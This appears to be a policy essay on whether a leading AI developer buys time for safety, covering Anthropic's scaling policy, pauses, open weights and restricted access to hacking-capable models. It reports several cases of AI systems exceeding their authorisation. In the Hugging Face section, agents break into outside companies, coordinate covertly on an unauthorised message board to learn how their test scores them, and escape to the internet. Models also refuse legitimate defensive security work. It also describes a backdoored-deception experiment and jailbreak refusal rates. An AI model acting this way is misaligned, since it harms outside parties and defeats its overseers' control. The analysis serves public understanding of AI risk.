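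The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that safety research requires frontier models, because otherwise a careful company could study safety without joining the race. The second is that a lead gives the developer a useful amount of time. The third is that the developer uses that time for safety instead of extending its lead. The fourth is that rivals copy its safety practices, since one safe company is little help if the others are careless.

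Dario Amodei calls the last part the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to push other companies to adopt them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also admits to "a real tension": a company in front can influence the others more, but being in front speeds up the whole field.

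### Doing safety research on the best models

In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was planning a version of the company's model Claude with the secret goal of slipping the word "paperclip" into its answers, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, which describes the project, reports that Anthropic thought leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers about them.

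Hubinger needed a model he could retrain, which in 2023 usually meant working for a developer. Outsiders can now run experiments like his on open-weight models much stronger than the Claude models of that time. So the premise applies mainly to problems that first appear in the most capable models.

Some safety problems can be studied only on models capable enough to produce them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's models broke into several organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic had the fullest access to these models, but it admitted afterwards that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

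Frontier models might also do safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this in August 2026. Its current title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is narrower. The researchers gave Claude a model with a known fault, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Claude had to reduce the fault without much damage to the model's general abilities. It proposed training methods and data, tested the results on public benchmarks and tried again.

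Claude found methods that worked for all ten faults in the study. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark Claude had not worked with, in long simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks.

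The study measures how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closes. On deception, Anthropic reports 85 percent for the automated researchers and 20 percent for the humans. If a model started out honest in 60 percent of test cases, the automated researchers' method would raise that to 94 percent and the humans' method to 68 percent.

The comparison favours Claude, because it could refine its methods over many rounds while the humans had only one attempt. That doesn't explain everything, since giving Claude the humans' ideas as a starting point did not improve its results. A more important limit is that every fault in the study already had a public benchmark, so Claude could see whether it was succeeding. That isn't possible with a fault nobody has thought to measure.

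*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) develops this objection. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, setting aside the possibilities that the AI sabotages the research or that nobody finds a solution. It argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so AIs doing the research could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

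The August study supports the leader argument less than it first seems to. Fixes that Claude developed on smaller models also worked on larger ones, so some of this work doesn't need the largest model. A strong model seems to be a useful safety researcher, but, as with capability research, the leader's advantage lasts only until it releases the model.

Outside evaluators could share that advantage if developers let them in early, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither has quite given evaluators the employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

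### How much time a lead buys

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 167, and the runner-up had 165. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 14 by Epoch AI's more recent estimate. At either rate, a two-point gain takes about seven weeks, so the leader could have stopped improving for that long before the runner-up drew level.

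The best score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which compares that model with the current leader. If no rival had beaten 167 by then, the new leader would have been at least six points ahead, or about five months. That assumption is generous to the leader, because Google alone released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

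These figures are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, is about three points wide, which is more than the gap in September. If the ranges for the two September models were similar, the runner-up might have been level with Astra or more than three months behind it. In a November table from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, systems from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google were within 20 points of each other, and each had a margin of error of more than 20 points.

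A leader can use up a seven-week lead by stopping completely for seven weeks or by working a quarter more slowly than its rivals for 28 weeks. The second option suits research that takes a long time but doesn't need many people. These figures hold only if the rivals keep their pace and the leader's safety work doesn't improve its capabilities.

It also assumes that AI progress doesn't speed up. A lead measured in points buys less time when everyone moves faster:

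| Progress at the frontier | Two-point lead | Six-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7.4 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 15 points a year | 6.9 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 30 points a year | 3.5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 150 points a year | 5 days | 2 weeks |

The third row shows a doubling in the rate of progress, which is one of Anthropic's tests for whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. A careful leader would most want to slow down at that point, but a two-point lead would give it less than a month to do so. Automated safety researchers might get more done in that month, but only on problems they can measure.

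Leads also tend to be short. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI calculates that the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lead gives time for safety only if a careful developer has it when the danger comes, and the company in front in September was not the one that emphasizes the leader argument most.

A longer lead would give a company more time for safety work, but it would also increase the political dangers described earlier. A seven-week lead gives it little political power and little time. Seven weeks is enough to repair a faulty testing system, for example, but probably not to work out how to control an AI smarter than its developers.

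### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the clearest promise by a frontier developer to give up its lead. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

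Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy first. It had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having done so, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, though not the detailed warning signs it had promised.

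That same month, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The log also shows that in 2024 the company, to its credit, admitted finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them.

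On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that earlier versions promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

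The difference between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for all developers matters most for AI that could fully automate the work of a large research team. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case that even a well-resourced government couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and a risk report with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic could carry out all of these substantial measures and still not meet that standard.

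Anthropic's reason is that safety depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful research. Anthropic concedes that this "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that no threshold had been crossed, because crossing one could force it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause.

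The second reason is persuasive, and the February statement shows how much room for judgement there was. The first makes sense for a company in the middle of the field, but it undermines the case for a leader. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When leads last weeks, a promise to pause only with a significant lead may never apply. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, which leaves the decision to whoever runs the company.

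Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to act as a check on the company, and in April it gained the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. But Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they went beyond the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

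An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scoring them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's models had been able to share messages this way for months, and that the company discovered this only after the attack. OpenAI therefore took longer to notice the problem than a seven-week lead would have given it to fix one.

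Other developers found similar failures. Anthropic searched the records of 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had broken into a company. After the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent the accidents, but it may have affected how the company responded. Anthropic searched its own records and published its findings within days of OpenAI's announcement, while Google said nothing about the May attacks for four months. This difference in openness doesn't show that either company would give up a lead.

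### What the pauses covered and cost

The attack led developers to stop some of their work, which was the first real test of the third premise. Most of the early pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Anthropic's November delay concerned pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. The table also includes two models that developers held back from release in 2026.

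| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Effect on its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos, its most powerful model, from general release | February to June | Amodei thinks it gave up much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | Astra still took first place on Epoch AI's index in September |
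| Anthropic | Hacking tests with outside companies and the riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in August | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | From September until it trusts its new safeguards | Google released four frontier models in October and November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October release | It lost a planned upgrade to its best public model |
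| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | About six weeks, less whatever smaller experiments make up |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it announced its August pause. Anthropic announced its own pause two weeks later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says OpenAI's broader September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

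So developers do sometimes stop, even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's August pause came after something had gone wrong. The leader argument depends on a developer slowing down beforehand because of a risk it foresees.

Anthropic's November delay is closer to that. Amodei says no incident prompted it and he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and to move sensitive training onto isolated computers, where it is harder to steal. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay comes to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, which would be most of a lead like the one in September. Amodei therefore has some grounds for calling the delay "very substantial".

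Outsiders can't check the six-week delay, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. It accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It also notes that the company's products kept arriving on time. New versions of Fable and Mythos came out ten days before Anthropic listed on the stock market. Investors evidently weren't very worried about the delay, since the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

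The real loss from the delay may appear only in 2027, when the model would otherwise have gone on sale. Holding back Mythos looks like a larger sacrifice, because Anthropic had a finished product and a lead of several months. But a developer that withholds its best model from customers can still use it for its own research, so it may fall behind in sales while moving ahead in the AI race.

In November Anthropic adopted a rule that deals with part of this problem. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving later models' capabilities, though it can use it for safety research. If a new model made research 20 percent faster, two weeks without it would set capabilities research back by 2.8 days. The rule gives safety researchers a short head start with little delay to capabilities research, but Anthropic decides for itself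 which research counts as safety work.

### How much developers spend on safety

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power for safety in a sample week in July, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. One week may not be typical, and some safety research needs people more than chips. Still, 6 percent is low for a company that justifies building frontier models by saying it can make them safe.

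The figure may have risen since. UA.News reports that dozens of capabilities engineers have moved to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 others are following. It is hard to judge the size of the change without knowing how many people worked in each area before.

A leading developer also faces commercial pressure to keep releasing models. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, and that it isn't clear what return its safety spending brings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged its models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so listing one doesn't mean the company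 expects it to happen. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a public statement, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff did understand but were "locked in a race".

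The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure on it, but stresses that he didn't call it fake. His criticism directly challenges the leader argument because it applies even if the leader is sincere and well informed. If competition determines how fast a company moves, replacing its staff with more careful people won't slow it down much.

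Coxon had worked at both companies and gained nothing obvious by speaking. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. But he was one researcher, and his work on pretraining didn't necessarily show him how senior executives weighed the risks.

His colleague Hubinger, by then a senior safety researcher, conceded a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead admitted that the company has no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. If so, extra time is valuable, but nobody can say how much would be enough.

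A few days later, Amodei published the first part of his essay on slowing down. He didn't name Coxon, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found that he gave much the same diagnosis. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and that Anthropic had had incidents similar to, but less serious than, the Hugging Face attack. He disagreed with Coxon about the remedy, writing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, but that slowing down would depend on agreements with other companies and governments.

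The November delay goes further than that, because Anthropic didn't make it conditional on what its rivals did. If Coxon's argument is right, such steps will stay small. The six-week delay is consistent with that, though a delay of six months would count against it.

Even a leader that resisted the pressure might want something most people don't. Lotz cites earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees now believe humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Amodei disputes the reporting and has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. But a company far enough ahead would be the first to face the choice of whether to hand over authority, and its staff's views would then matter a great deal.

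### Whether rivals copy the leader

Amodei says hiring helps good practices spread. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so it helps to check his account against what rivals have adopted.

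The scaling policy is the best example. Other leading developers published similar policies after Anthropic's in 2023, according to Obsolete. These policies typically list dangerous capabilities, how the company will test for them, and the safeguards each one requires. Before 2023, outsiders had no comparable document for judging a developer's conduct.

But the policies that spread were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its version, the *Preparedness Framework*, that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic also made part of its policy depend on what competitors did. There is no sign that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, but the competitive pressure that makes companies imitate each other's safeguards can also lead them to similar exceptions.

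A more recent case is Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators observe its work. OpenAI matched it soon after Amodei made it, and in late September the White House and six technology companies signed an accord that recommended similar steps. That is quick for any industry, but the promise was fairly easy to make because it didn't require a company to stop any of its work.

Developers have been less likely to copy each other's expensive safety steps. A few hours after Amodei announced the November delay, OpenAI's leaders published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They didn't announce a matching delay, although OpenAI had already paused some of its training in September. Less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, Google had released the last of its four new models and said that model ranked first in a comparison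 of coding agents.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning first, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as joining it. Both companies had just discovered that their agents had attacked outsiders, so Anthropic may have been reacting to its own accidents more than to OpenAI's example.

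Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt the whole strategy, because Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A company that stayed a few months behind could still publish its safety methods, recruit people who care about them and let evaluators in, and it would put less pressure on others to speed up.

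## Whether open models and wider access are the answer to concentration

A leading developer's intentions matter less if everyone else has AI that is nearly as good. Many critics of concentration therefore want to spread capable AI more widely, mainly by publishing models' weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he shares their worry. In June 2026 he told leaders at the G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he also said no single lab should make the decisions, and warned that AI's real dangers could become an excuse for giving power to a few.

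Altman returned to the subject in an August podcast, saying that some people were so frightened of losing control of AI that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes this as a dig at Amodei. Wheatley notes that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed, although it published the weights of two others in 2025. Altman was asking governments to make the rules, which is compatible with OpenAI keeping its technology to itself. Many people who share his worry about concentration want much more than government rules.

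### The case for publishing weights

The US technology industry made its case for open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

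The letter argues, among other things, that a developer can't cut off a customer that has its own copy of the model. That risk had become real in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models (Newsday, 2026). A French company running an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept working.

The signatories also argue that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal workings and retrain it, as well as ask it questions. But developers can publish weights without the training data, which is the better place to look for secret loyalties, so open weights alone don't allow a complete inspection.

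Third, the signatories argue that competition keeps AI's benefits from ending up in a few hands. Chinese open-weight models are already gaining ground with American companies because they are cheaper and work well enough, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Such competition limits what closed developers can charge and makes their threats to cut off customers less frightening, but it does much less to restrain a president who controls the army and most of the chips.

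Many signatories of the letter asking the government not to restrict open models would gain from more of them. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres. OpenAI's motives are harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's name appeared only on an expanded list of signatories that Microsoft posted. The same month, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing an open model.

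### Why published weights are hard to control

To stop misuse, a closed developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that screen requests and answers, and bans customers who keep trying. The screening programs and bans work only on the developer's own servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't take back the downloaded copies. The letter's signatories concede that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

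People can get round the safeguards on closed models too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, when tested with prompts designed to do this, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of forbidden hacking requests and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. Astra still complied with roughly one request in twelve. But OpenAI can block a method once it discovers it, which Moonshot and Meta can't do for an open model running on someone else's computer.

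The signatories reply that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. Amodei disputes this in Anthropic's response, published three days after the letter. He says broad access may well help attackers more, and he is most worried about biology. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even if everything goes well. If he is right, giving both sides the same model favours the attacker.

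Hacking is less one-sided, because defenders can use the same search as attackers to find flaws and fix them. But each fix still has to reach everyone who runs the program. Suppose 100,000 organisations run a program with a serious flaw, and 95 percent of them install the fix within a month. An attacker then has 5,000 targets left, and AI makes it easier to try them all.

Hugging Face's experience in July supports the signatories. While responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents, the company tried to use Anthropic's models, which refused because the work looked like hacking. It said it was forced to use a Chinese open model instead (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). This is one case, and it concerns hacking, where defenders have better prospects than in biology. But the attackers were a closed developer's own agents, so it is hard to argue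 that keeping weights private would have kept everyone safe.

Amodei doesn't want to ban open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and points out that banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. The model that worries him most might be a closed one, trained in secret for the Chinese army. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He admits that the tests would work only if they were global, which would require China's agreement.

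Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells access to closed models and has never released an open-weight one. A testing rule could favour closed developers if passing the tests required safeguards that open-weight models can't have. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models in the US would favour closed systems and let other countries lead in open ones.

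### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. The model came close enough to the best American models to prompt the campaign that produced the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were due for release. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model is given known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn them into working attacks. In the other test, it tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average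 ExploitBench score for American models comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to running any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
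| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The testers switched off the American models' outside safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and an intentional entry point. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access.

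The danger K3 added depends on what attackers could already download. The previous best open model for hacking, GLM-5.2, scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the network attack. K3 did clearly better, but still fell far short of the closed models.

No major attack appears to have been publicly traced to K3 by late November 2026, but that is only mildly reassuring. Someone who runs K3 on their own computers leaves no record with Moonshot, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Four months is also a short time to discover a careful intruder.

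Moonshot took more precautions with K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. It removed hacking-related material from the training data, saying it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the problems, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The failure rate doubled, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures.

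By early November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) had reported that the model was available to download. In Moonshot's own table of results, reproduced in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it scores 74.7 percent on ExploitBench and Astra scores 100 percent. Kimi's score is almost the average of the best American models in July, which fits the usual lag of about four months for open models. But Moonshot and the governments probably ran the test differently, and OpenAI suspects that models have seen some of ExploitBench's answers in training.

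The table also shows that one developer's restraint can achieve little, since a DeepSeek model scored 85.7 percent on the hacking test that Moonshot had tried to make its own model worse at. Moonshot's rule is also tied to the absolute frontier, which moves as closed models become better at hacking, so Moonshot could publish more dangerous weights without breaking the rule.

### What open weights leave concentrated

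Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but most people and many companies would have to rent chips to run it, often from one of the hyperscalers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which ITHome calculates take up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after compression. That is far too much for a home computer. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the compressed version takes at least 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5).

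Moonshot also ran out of computing capacity, so it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips serve those customers. But Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs an agreement with Moonshot before offering K3.1 Pro to others as a service. A developer can therefore publish its weights and still have some say over who competes with it.

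Training the next model takes even more chips, and governments can restrict those. On 16 November the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round export controls by renting American chips abroad, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers now have to identify who is using them. If the rule works, it could slow the companies that publish many of the best open weights, and closed American developers would face less competition from them.

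Open developers may also depend on closed ones for training data. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal and useful technique. But if he is even partly right, open models would fall further behind whenever a leading developer kept its best model in-house, because rivals couldn't train on its answers. Open weights would therefore be weakest as a check on power while a developer was withholding its best model.

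Distribution is concentrated too. Few people who use a chatbot through an app will choose the model behind it. The company that runs the app decides which model to use, what instructions to give it and what happens to the conversations. An open model makes it cheaper for a new company to build a competing app, but it still has to persuade people to switch.

### Restricted access to Mythos and Astra

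Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. The aim of the plan, called Project Glasswing, was for them to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

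On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards that blocked or limited risky work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without those safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it. Within days the US government's order against foreign users shut off both. Anthropic objected that other models already had the ability in question, and about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, The Next Web reports. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the latest version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

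OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking work. Forlini reports that OpenAI first gave full access to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and declined to name the companies. It planned to expand access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the programme's two tiers as of August, before Astra came out. Daybreak Blue removed the external safeguards against hacking from OpenAI's main model, and Daybreak Red offered a specialised hacking model.

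The developers chose the recipients, although the US government showed that it could overrule them. Anthropic's first group included Google and Amazon, two of its largest investors. Any sensible list would include them, because their software and data centres serve a large part of the internet, so their selection isn't evidence of favouritism. But a company that chooses which others get a security advantage will always be suspected of it, and OpenAI made that suspicion harder to answer by keeping its list private.

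Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, calls the result a "permissioned frontier". His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

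Public bodies have had to ask for permission too. Wondrasek reports in *Anthropic's Two-Tier AI Strategy and the Governance Questions That Follow* that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. The claim comes from a software company's blog and warrants some caution, but it illustrates the critics' point well, because an agency responsible for protecting hundreds of millions of people had to seek a company's approval.

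The developers' best defence is that restricting access gives people time to fix flaws. If open models reach a given level of hacking ability about four months after closed ones, defenders with early access have about that long to find and repair the worst flaws. The ten thousand flaws found suggest that the time was useful. This justifies temporary early access for people who fix software that everyone uses. It is a weaker justification for keeping the list secret or letting a seller of AI decide who may study it.

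### Between secrecy and full release

Developers could publish weights after a delay. Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for eleven days after the model's launch. That gave two governments time to test the model and publish their results, but it would have left little time for repairs if they had found something terrible. A longer delay would leave more time to fix software, but it would keep everyone outside the company working with older AI. A year's delay by American developers would also achieve little while Chinese developers publish comparable weights after four months. No realistic delay would be long enough to prepare for biological threats if Amodei is right that building defences takes years.

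Vetted access lets a developer monitor users and remove someone who turns out to be dangerous. Users give up some privacy in exchange. Anthropic, for example, keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. People without the right credentials or an established employer may never get in, including some of the independent researchers most likely to embarrass the developer. An outside panel could choose the recipients instead, under published rules and with a right of appeal, which would take the choice away from a company with products to sell. But if a government appointed the panel, it would gain another way to decide who has capable AI, and Forethought estimates that heads of government account for the larger share of coup risk.

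Konwinski wants a research commons, an open institution where scientists from many universities and companies could work at the frontier. It would need public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He argues that more researchers would find more mistakes, as happened in aviation and medicine. He also argues that nobody should have to join a secretive company to do important work. The letter's signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing power for researchers and start-ups.

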